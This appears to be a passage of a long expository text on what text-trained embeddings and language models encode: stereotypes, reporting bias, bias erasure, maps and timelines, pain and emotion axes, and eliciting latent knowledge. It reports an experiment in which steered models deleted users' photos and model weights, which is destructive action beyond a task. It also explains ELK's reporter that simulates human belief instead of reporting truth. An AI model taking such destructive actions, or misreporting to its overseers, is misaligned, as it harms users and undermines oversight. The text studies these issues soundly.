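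The match was looser than in GloVe. In an embedding of recent Google News articles, women's share of each occupation accounted for half of the variation in occupations' gender associations (r² = 0.50, compared with 0.81 for a correlation of 0.90). In at least one decade, it accounted for only about 12 percent. When surnames replaced the words for women, the Hispanic share of each occupation accounted for 28 percent of the variation and the Asian share for less than 7 percent. The text, word lists and measure of association all differed from those of Caliskan and colleagues, so it is hard to say what caused the looser match.

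In every decade's embedding, occupations with as many women as men were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. If the vectors reflected only the census, these occupations would be halfway between the two. One possible reason for the difference is that writers for most of the century used "he" for a person of either sex. That would be a grammatical form of human framing, which could enter the vectors even if no reader had an opinion about the occupation.

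Garg and colleagues also had crowd workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with women or men. These stereotype scores accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the vectors' lean, while women's actual share of the same occupations accounted for 45 percent. To isolate the variation that the census figures don't explain, Garg and colleagues used women's share to predict both the lean and the stereotype score, then compared the errors. Suppose two occupations are each 60 percent women, but people regard only one as women's work. That occupation's stereotype score will be higher than women's share predicts, and if the vectors reflect the stereotype, its lean toward women will be too. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.81, so when an occupation's vector leans more toward women or men than the census figures predict, its stereotype score usually does too.

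In a preprint of the study, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put both measures into one regression. The stereotype scores stayed significant, but the actual shares did not. The vectors could still reflect who works in each occupation, because people form beliefs about occupations partly by seeing who does the work. If the shares shape the beliefs and the beliefs shape the text, the shares explain nothing further in a regression that already includes the beliefs. The published version reports separate regressions instead.

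Embeddings can also be compared with measured stereotypes. Psychologists asked Princeton students in 1933 and 1969 which adjectives applied to Chinese people. Where an adjective's score had changed, its association with Chinese surnames in the embeddings tended to change in the same direction, and the survey changes accounted for 47 percent of the variation. The vectors seem to be a reasonably accurate record of what other Americans thought of Chinese people, though they are worthless as a record of what Chinese people are like. The adjectives most strongly associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, and "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990.

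Embeddings can be compared across countries instead of across time. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained a separate embedding on tweets from each country. They then compared the gender bias of themed word lists, such as words about government, with World Bank figures on gender gaps. With many lists and many gaps, some pairs will match by chance, so they included four lists of randomly chosen words for comparison.

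### Younger online than at work

Most nurses are women, so when an embedding associates nursing with women, it is hard to tell whether the association reflects the stereotype or the statistic. Age is an easier case because the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. If word vectors associate women with younger ages than men, a real age difference in the workforce can't be the reason.

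In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) used the vectors of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, to place 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", on two scales, one from female to male and one from young to old. Categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

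These scales aren't in years, so the correlation doesn't show how large the error is, but a second experiment does. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They supplied men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience. More recent models may behave differently.

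Images had the same fault. In every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, women in production and in service industries were older than men, but in Google Images the men were older. They could compare the census data only for whole industries, because no figures give age and gender together for single occupations. A collection of images can have this fault even if every image is accurate. On the film site IMDb, they could work out celebrities' true ages from biographies and dated photographs, and the women were 6.5 years younger than the men. The error arises when a person or a training algorithm treats the people pictured as a sample of the population.

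Even so, the associations in GPT-2 Large helped predict the real age distribution in the census. Chiefs of staff are probably older than interns, and the model's age scale reflects that difference as well as the distortion.

### Black sheep and the rates at which people mention things

The desert town with its rare snowfall was an example of reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) gives real examples from phrase counts in about a trillion words of web text. The word "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed". People are described as late fifteen times as often as on time. Phrases such as "my eyes" outnumber phrases such as "my spleen" by nearly 400 to 1, although almost everyone has two eyes and one spleen. The paper also repeats a story that Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone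 born before 1900 was famous, because it had no entries for anyone else from that time.

They explain the pattern by the expectation that speakers be informative and relevant. People leave out what everyone already knows, so they say "a blue pencil" but seldom "a yellow pencil". But they do report unsurprising things that matter to them, such as the houses lost in a forest fire, and leave out rare things that don't, such as a scratch on someone's left arm.

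With a little arithmetic one can see how large the effect may be. A flock has 1,000 sheep, of which 50 are black and 950 white. Someone writes about each sheep once and mentions its colour for 40 percent of the black sheep and 2 percent of the white ones. The text then contains 20 black sheep, 19 white sheep and 961 sheep of no stated colour. Anyone who went by the stated colours would conclude that 51 percent of the flock is black, about ten times the true share. In general:

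odds of black in the text = true odds × (mention rate for black / mention rate for white)

20/19 = 50/950 × 0.40/0.02

A researcher who knows that writers mention a sheep's colour twenty times as often when it is black as when it is white can divide 20/19 by 20 and recover the true odds of 50 to 950. If she thinks the ratio is ten, she will estimate that 9.5 percent of the sheep are black instead of 5 percent. If she doesn't know the ratio, she can't recover the odds from the text, because a flock of 513 black and 487 white sheep whose owner mentions either colour 3.9 percent of the time would produce the same counts of 20, 19 and 961. The share of black sheep is a latent variable in the sense of the theorems above, and the counts don't identify it.

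More text of the same kind makes no difference. With a million sheep there would be about 20,000 black and 19,000 white ones in the text, which is still 51 percent, and the only improvement would be a smaller standard error around the wrong number. (The idiom "the black sheep of the family" makes matters worse, because it adds mentions without adding any sheep.)

For some events the true counts exist, so one can work out the mention rates. Gordon and Van Durme give the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 and the number of times that phrases like "plane crash" and "car accident" appear in the web text. Dividing one by the other gives the last column:

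| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text includes crashes from other years and countries, so the rows are mainly useful for comparison with each other. A plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. But a person who has the accident statistics doesn't need the text to learn how often planes crash. Mention rates would be useful if they also applied to cases without statistics, but Gordon and Van Durme expect them to vary by genre, and even between newspapers.

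Sentences reveal expectations as well as events, so a system that interprets them better might get around part of the problem. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that software could look for such sentences. These clues can help a large language model predict whole passages, so its training encourages it to use them in a way that building a table of word pairs doesn't. But the clues are limited. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils aren't always blue, but not how many are yellow.

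A photograph of a sheep shows its colour whether or not anyone thinks the colour worth mentioning, so pictures avoid one source of error in text. Paik and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, collected people's judgments of the colours of 521 common objects. Text-only models predicted colours closer to the frequencies in text than to those judgments, and models also trained on images did better. But photographers choose their subjects. If they photographed each black sheep three times as often as each white one, black sheep would make up 150 of every 1,100 photographs, or 14 percent. That is much closer to the true 5 percent than the figure from text, but still almost three times too high. The photographs that Guilbeault and colleagues studied contain this kind of error, so adding images to a model's training data can replace errors caused by writers' choices with errors caused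 by photographers' choices.

### Removing a direction

Engineers who want to remove human framing from an embedding usually start with gender. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues took differences such as "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man", and found the direction g that these differences have in common. If g has length 1, one can delete everything that a word's vector v has in that direction:

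v′ = v − (v · g) g

For example, let g be (0.6, 0.8) and let the vector for "nurse" be (1, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so v′ is (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3). The new vector is at right angles to g, so "nurse" no longer leans toward "she" or "he" along g. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for words that have no gender by definition, but not for words like "grandmother".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the associations survive in which words remain close together. They took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with men or women before the correction and had an algorithm sort the corrected vectors into two clusters, without giving it any information about gender. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the correction. "Nurse" had moved away from the words for women,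 but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had moved with it. A person or program that knows the original associations of a few of these words can infer the rest.

Later methods guarantee that a linear predictor can't use the vectors to tell which way a word originally leaned. Suppose each word is labeled 1 if it leaned toward women and 0 if it leaned toward men. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that, by any of the usual convex measures of error, no linear predictor of the label from the vectors can beat always guessing the overall proportion of 1s if and only if both groups of words have the same average vector. It also gives a formula for the smallest change to the vectors that makes the averages equal. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found suggest that the averages were still far apart after g was removed.

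The erasure guarantee covers only linear predictors. If half the words that leaned toward women are at −1 on some axis and half are at 1, and the words that leaned toward men are all at 0, both groups average 0 and a linear predictor gains nothing from that axis. Squaring the coordinate separates the groups perfectly, and the later layers of a neural network can do something similar. Erasure, like probing, works only for labelled concepts.

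### Fact and stereotype in the same direction

Suppose a single number x measures how far each occupation leans toward women, and x is the sum of one part that follows women's actual share of the occupation and another that follows the stereotype. An engineer wants to erase the stereotype and has scores for it alone. A linear method can only replace x with ax + c, where a and c are constants. The covariance of ax + c with the stereotype scores is a times the covariance of x with them, so it is zero only if a is zero. The method must therefore give every occupation the same value, which erases the information about women's actual share along with the stereotype.

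When vectors have more than one direction, a fact may partly survive the erasure of one of them, but the correlations limit how much. In GPT-2 Large, gender lean and age had a correlation of 0.87, so gender lean accounts for about 76 percent of the variation in age. If an engineer erased gender lean from those vectors, any linear reading of age from the remainder would be uncorrelated with gender lean and could match at most the other 24 percent of the variation. Some of the lost 76 percent is the distortion that Guilbeault and colleagues documented, but some is presumably true, such as the difference in age between interns and chiefs of staff.

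The vectors don't show how much of a word's x comes from fact and how much from stereotype. An x of 0.6 for "nurse" could come entirely from women's share of nursing jobs, or 0.4 could come from that share and 0.2 from stereotype. An engineer with census figures could do better by correcting each word separately. She would fit a line that predicts x from women's share of each occupation and, if it gave 0.4 for nursing, move "nurse" to 0.4. But the line would include any exaggeration that applies equally to all occupations, so the correction would not remove it. Many words also have no census figures to check against. One is "hysterical", which, according to Garg and colleagues, was among the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 but had left the top hundred by 1990.

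Which gender associations to remove from an embedding also depends on its use, not only on whether they match census figures. An economist estimating the make-up of a workforce from old newspapers would keep women's share of nursing jobs and remove the stereotype. An employer ranking applicants for a nursing job has good reason to remove both, because even an accurate share is no evidence about an individual applicant.

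## Reading place, time, colour and feeling from text-trained models

Stereotypes about an occupation can influence who enters it, so even census figures are not wholly independent of what people think. A city's latitude is a cleaner test because it does not depend on people's opinions. If a probe can predict cities' latitudes from the vectors of a model trained only on text, those vectors contain structure that corresponds to measurable geography. Researchers have run this kind of test on places and dates, and also on pain, emotion and colour, where the facts are partly about people.

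### Maps from text

The best-known result is from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the names of 39,585 places to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the model's vector at the end of each name. They tested how well a linear probe could read latitude and longitude from these vectors. For the largest model, R² was 0.91. (R² is the share of variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.) A probe for the year of death of 37,539 historical figures reached 0.84. A probe for the locations of schools, churches and bridges within New York City did much worse, with an R² of 0.36.

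Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that language models learn something more coherent than a huge collection of superficial statistics. But fairly simple statistics had produced maps before. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured how similar the contexts of 50 large American cities' names were in samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. They then arranged the cities on a plane so that names with similar contexts were close together. The arrangement's correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. Newspapers tend to discuss neighbouring cities in similar articles, which is enough to produce a rough map.

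Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point out that the earlier method could not distinguish a map from its mirror image with north and south swapped. A probe avoids this problem because the researcher trains it on real coordinates, but this also means that part of what looks like a map in the model comes from the researcher.

The method also works on places that don't exist. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found the geography of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A map in the vectors therefore shows that the writers had some arrangement of places in mind. We need survey data to distinguish Toronto's real position from Mordor's fictional one.

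### The same test without a language model

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test on the same places and people, but with static embeddings. He represented each name as the average of its words' fixed vectors, so "Lake of the Ozarks" became the mean of four vectors. No network processed the name, and word order made no difference. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

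Averaging is a crude way to represent a name. The United States has 31 Washington Counties, and an average of word vectors can't tell which one a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the articles it has links with and the words around links to it. Its vectors cover 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the people. On those items, the results were:

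| Vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error in km | R² for year of death | Median error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B (a language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
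| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and nearly match Llama-2's on years of death. They have an advantage, because each name has already been matched to the right article and the test places also came from Wikipedia. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can support most of this decoding, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

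Pythia and the article vectors also perform less similarly on places than R² suggests. Pythia's typical error is half that of the article vectors. But R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can cancel out thousands of small improvements elsewhere.

### How much comes from knowing the country

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the further objection that the model might represent only which country each place is in, and the probe might learn where the countries are from its training coordinates.

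A predictor that uses only a city's country can still get a high R² for latitude. For example, Auckland and Dunedin are at latitudes −37 and −46, and Oslo and Tromsø are at 60 and 70. If the predictor always gives the average of the country's two cities, it predicts −41.5 for New Zealand and 65 for Norway. Its squared errors add up to 90.5, compared with about 11,433 for always predicting the overall average of 11.75. R² is therefore 1 − 90.5/11,433, or 0.99, although the predictor doesn't place Dunedin south of Auckland.

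Barenholtz did the same with the real data. An oracle that predicted each place's position as the average of the training places in its true country had an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2-7B. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitudes and 0.23 with the true longitudes, and GloVe's had almost none (0.06 and 0.05). Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from assigning places to the right country.

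People rely on similar shortcuts. Louwerse and Zwaan describe an older experiment in which people misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, is further west than San Diego, California. Reno is further west, but people seem to infer a city's position from its state's, and Nevada as a whole is east of California.

Llama-2's vectors probably contain more detail than those within-country figures suggest, though. A probe for the whole world reduces its error most by getting the countries right, so training does little to make it use weaker signals about position inside them. When Barenholtz removed everything in the vectors that could be predicted linearly from the country and fitted a new probe to the rest, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing the part that the static vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Gurnee and Tegmark trained separate probes on places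 in the United States and got an R² of 0.80 to 0.86. Barenholtz didn't test static vectors on those places. Information about the country alone would give a score of zero there, but information about the state could account for much of the score, as country information does for the world.

The corresponding oracle for dates is less informative. Barenholtz found that knowing the century of someone's death gives an R² of 1.00, but the century is just the year of death rounded to a hundred years. No set of vectors ordered people well within a century, which is unsurprising because even Llama-2 is typically off by more than 80 years. This result doesn't show whether the model has an imprecise timeline or a set of labels for centuries.

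A stricter test is to leave a whole region out of the probe's training. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and found that the probe usually put that country's places in the right direction but at the wrong position. They suggest that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into ours. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and the predictions from every kind of vector were then worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. With the Americas left out, the typical error in longitude was more than 140 degrees. When periods of history were left out instead, the language models did a little better, with R² values of 0.11 and 0.19, but R² for the averaged word vectors stayed below zero.

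Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding doesn't settle whether language models have an internal map, and the results from static vectors seem to establish that. He doesn't claim that the models lack one. He tested nothing larger than Llama-2-7B, and his comparison doesn't distinguish richer word associations from something of a different kind. Gurnee and Tegmark provide separate evidence from single neurons. They found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity follows the release dates of songs, books and films. When they fixed its activity at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous work came out. The same experiment can't be run on a table of static vectors, because it makes no such predictions.

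### Why geography leaves a pattern in text

Karkada and colleagues explain where these maps come from. Their central assumption is that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Under this symmetry, January and March are related in the same way as June and August.

One can check that this gives a ring. Suppose the association between two months n months apart is cos(30° × n), so that it is 1 for a month with itself, 0 at three months and −1 at six. Give each month a vector (cos θ, sin θ), with θ increasing by 30° a month. January is then (1, 0), April (0, 1) and July (−1, 0). For any two months,

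cos θ₁ cos θ₂ + sin θ₁ sin θ₂ = cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

so the dot products reproduce the whole table of associations with only two numbers per month. In real text the associations have a more complicated shape, which adds faster and weaker waves to the ring.

History doesn't repeat like the calendar, so the years form an open curve instead of a ring. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) traces such a curve in Llama-2-7B for works released between 1950 and 2020. Karkada and colleagues show that a linear probe can still estimate the year by adding up waves. In a simplified example, the years lie on a scale x from −1 to 1 and the slowest wave is sin(πx/2). A probe that multiplies this wave by 0.81 estimates x = 0.5 as 0.57 and x = 1 as 0.81. If it also adds −0.09 times a faster wave, sin(3πx/2), the estimates become 0.51 and 0.90. Each further wave improves the estimates. On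 a map, the waves run in two directions. The vectors of American states in word embeddings and language models vary slowly from one side of the country to the other, roughly as the theory predicts.

This may also explain part of the failure on missing continents. A linear probe that used only the slowest wave and was trained only on the middle half of the scale would read x = 1 as about 0.68, because the wave flattens towards its peak. The probe would misread positions outside its training range even though the vectors contained the whole timeline.

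The pattern doesn't depend on sentences that state it outright. Karkada and colleagues deleted every association between two months from a table of word associations based on Wikipedia, and the months still formed a ring in calendar order. Their associations with seasonal words such as "ski" were enough to produce the ring.

To find which words link place names to their locations, Barenholtz compared 15,923 common words with the names and picked out those whose similarity to a name changed most with longitude or latitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to words for American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places were closer to "dengue". These words are only illustrations, because he chose them for being extreme, but they show how a representation can be both accurate and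 full of human framing. A probe can partly predict longitude from spelling because Britain colonised much of Asia, Africa and Oceania. A surveyor who knew nothing of human history would agree with the longitudes, but would have no reason to expect spelling to help predict them.

### Pain and emotion

Researchers use the same method to look for feelings in language models. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 200 short sentences that each end with "I feel:". Half describe something painful, such as an injury, a loss or a humiliation. The others describe fear, anger, things going badly, harmless bodily sensations or nothing in particular. For each of 25 language models, they subtracted the average vector of the other sentences from that of the painful ones, and removed the main patterns of variation among the non-painful sentences. They call the resulting direction the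 pain axis.

They measured the axis by its AUC, the chance that a painful sentence scores higher on it than a non-painful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On sentences not used to calculate the axis, the language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, Barenholtz's averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88, and the best classifier based on surface features such as keywords scored 0.73. The language models had a clearer advantage in telling pain from intense pleasure. All 25 could do this, while the static word vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71.

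Tagliabue and colleagues also wanted to show that the axis represents pain specifically and not unpleasantness in general. Their evidence was a cosine of only 0.12 between the pain axis and a similar axis for fear, but that value depends on which sentences one subtracts to obtain each axis. Suppose one coordinate stands for unpleasantness and another for whatever is special to pain, with painful sentences at (1, 1), fearful ones at (1, 0) and neutral ones at (0, 0). Measured from the neutral sentences, pain and fear have a cosine of 0.71. Subtracting the fearful sentences from the painful ones instead leaves (0, 1), whose cosine with fear is zero by construction. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured both axes from neutral sentences, the cosine rose to 0.58. Barenholtz found nearly the same change in static vectors, from 0.05 to 0.61 for GloVe.

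Emotions gave similar results. In work Barenholtz describes, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions without naming the emotion, and then read the emotion from the model's vectors. The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories from a replication with 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. A story about grief that never uses the word still contains related details such as a funeral or an empty chair, much as text with the links between months deleted still mentions skiing.

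Hardly anyone thinks that a fixed table of word vectors feels pain. If such a table can separate painful sentences from others with a score of 0.85, a successful separation in a language model isn't by itself evidence that the model feels anything, or that it doesn't. It shows that people describe pain in different words from other things. The axis also reflects the researchers' own idea of pain, which includes prolonged confusion and having to act against one's values.

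In the latest version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues reply that they ran the static test themselves and got almost the same scores, 0.84 to 0.88, but they argue that the pain axis has other properties that static vectors lack. They wrote 420 conversations. In some, the user insults, threatens or rejects the model, and in others the user describes their own grief, illness or abuse. In the language models, conversations of the first kind scored an average of 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain axis. In four static embeddings, the difference was between −0.44 and 0.30.

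This difference between the two kinds of vector is real but unsurprising. "You're an idiot" and "I'm an idiot" have nearly the same average word vector, but a language model must distinguish them to predict the reply. When Tagliabue and colleagues had users aim the same insults at themselves, the scores rose only about half as far above those for ordinary conversation. So the axis depends partly on who is the target and partly on other features of the conversation. The researchers also note that they read the vectors just before the model replies. The axis may therefore track the pain of whoever speaks next, which any good predictor of dialogue would have to represent. That would fit their oddest result, that conversations with users who had a migraine or a kidney stone scored lowest of all, below casual chat, since the next speaker in such a conversation is usually someone offering sympathy.

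To test the effect of changing the vectors, Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain axis to them while the models completed neutral sentences about things like putting receipts in a drawer. The models began to write that they were trapped, worthless or a failure. In another experiment, three Qwen 2.5 models chose between buttons. With the pain axis added, they pressed buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent without it. The middle-sized model answered factual questions as accurately as before, so adding the axis had not simply broken it.

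So the axis does more than sort sentences, at least in these models. It's less clear that it works as pain does. Pain usually makes animals try to end it, and the models didn't seek relief. The effect on their choices also held only within a narrow range of strengths. At half the strength it mostly disappeared, and at one and a half times the strength the choices depended on which button came first. The researchers had fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they feel pain. They acknowledge that the axis might make a model play a character in pain, and they don't claim that any model is conscious of it. Sofroniew and colleagues have similar causal evidence for emotions, and Barenholtz's test doesn't cover emotions either.

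### Colour and the human eye

The work on places tested whether the model had learned something about the world beyond the words, but even a perfect result for colour would be partly about people.

The human eye has three types of cone cell. Each type adds up the light it absorbs across all wavelengths, so the eye reduces any spectrum to three numbers. Suppose one unit of green light stimulates the long-wave cones by 1 and the middle-wave cones by 2, one unit of red light stimulates them by 2 and 1, and one unit of yellow light stimulates both by 3. (The short-wave cones hardly respond to any of these.) One unit of green and one of red together then stimulate both types by 3, just as the yellow does. A spectrometer would show two peaks for the mixture and one for the yellow, but a person would see the same colour. Lights that look the same but have different spectra are called metamers. Phone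 screens use them to show yellow without emitting any pure yellow light.

People use the word "yellow" for both lights, so ordinary text contains almost nothing about the difference, but it does contain how colours look to people. The wavelengths of light form a line from violet, at about 400 nanometres, to red, at about 700. Hues form a circle because people also see purples, which connect the two ends and have no wavelength of their own. Karkada and colleagues cite studies that found hues arranged in a circle inside language models. The months form a circle too, and the shape of the vectors doesn't show that the circle of months comes from the Earth's orbit while the circle of hues comes from the retina.

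In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared language models' vectors for English colour terms with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. The two structures were similar, especially for larger models, although the models had learned only from text. The vectors therefore accurately reflect human colour vision, and observers with different eyes would have no reason to arrive at the same structure.

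Huh and colleagues got a similar arrangement without using text. They counted how often pixel colours occurred near each other in small photographs, calculated the PMI of each pair, and placed colours with a high PMI close together. The result resembled both human judgments of colour and the arrangement from language models. They treat this as support for the idea that pictures and text lead to the same representation of the world.

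Some of the agreement between the photographs and the text probably comes from the world. Light changes gradually across most surfaces, so similar spectra tend to occur side by side, regardless of who is looking. But engineers build cameras for human eyes, so each pixel has only three numbers, and metamers (different spectra that look the same to people) had already merged before the counting began. Metamers also violate the assumption, in the theory behind the experiment, that different events always produce different observations. The photographs and the text agree partly because the text reflects human colour vision and cameras imitate it.

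Text also seems to preserve some information about other senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, tastes and other stimuli. The ratings correlated with people's in all six domains and reproduced both the colour wheel and the spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, had no particular advantage on the visual tasks. However, the researchers tested the models' answers, not their vectors, and the models may have drawn on the many written descriptions of colours and musical notes.

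In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people rated about 4,400 words for ordinary concepts. The models agreed with people best on features such as how emotional a word is, less well on how strongly people experience the concept through each sense, and least on which parts of the body they use with it. Models also trained on images did better on the visual features. Perhaps people write less about what their hands do with a cup than about what they feel because readers already know how to handle a cup.

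People born blind have also learned about colour mainly from language. In a 1992 experiment by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper, red–green colour-blind people judged how similar colours were. Their judgments were closer to those of people with normal vision when they worked from colour names than when they looked at the colours, so they had apparently learned relations they couldn't see.

Learning from language can involve more than picking up whatever people say most often. In 2019, Kim, Elli and Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults know about the appearance of animals. The two groups agreed least about colour, even though it is easier to put into words than shape or texture. In a later study, Bedny's group found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. They still expected the same colour more often for two bananas than for two cars, and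 could explain why.

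## Whether models separate what is true from what people believe

A model that predicts people's sentences well has to represent their mistakes, such as placing San Diego west of Reno, and it may also represent where the two cities really are. Anyone who reads facts from its vectors needs to know whether they have found what people believe or what is true.

### A reporter trained on human judgments

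*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans protect the diamond, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks equally good either way. To predict the video correctly when a plan involves tampering, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The engineers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

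They train the reporter on answers from people who have watched the videos. This could produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's state into human terms and reports where the diamond is. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would say after watching the video. Their answers to the question about the diamond compare as follows:

| What happens | Human judges | Direct translator | Human simulator |
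|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after taping a photograph over the lens, and the tape shows | No | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a fake that nobody can tell apart | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training videos are all like the first three rows, both reporters match every label, so the labels are no help in choosing between them. Adding videos like the last row makes the problem worse, because the human simulator then fits the labels better. If the judges are wrong about 10 videos in 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

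This is an identifiability problem, and it is hard to fix by rewarding some general property of honest answers. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the video, so its answers would vary a great deal without being more honest.

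Language models learn from text that resembles the judges' labels. When writers are right, stating the facts and predicting what people would write give the same answer.

### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels cause the problem, one could try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from a rule of logic, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). From the model's vectors for the two texts they subtract the average vector of all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts respectively, so that the last word alone doesn't separate them. They then fit a linear probe p, whose output should be the probability that a text is true, by minimising

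[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give 0.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy on it did not fall. What the model represents therefore seems separate from what it outputs, although they note that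 correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the extra text may simply have distracted the model.

The formula never mentions truth, however. A probe that gave 1 to every false text and 0 to every true one would also have a loss of zero, and Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which end of the scale to call true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove something much more general. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

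[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

for every question. A flat-earther's opinions pass the test too, because someone who answers "yes" to "Is the Earth flat?" also rejects the answer "no".

The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it would. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews and looked for a direction that separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. When they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then reproduced her wrong answers on new texts about companies.

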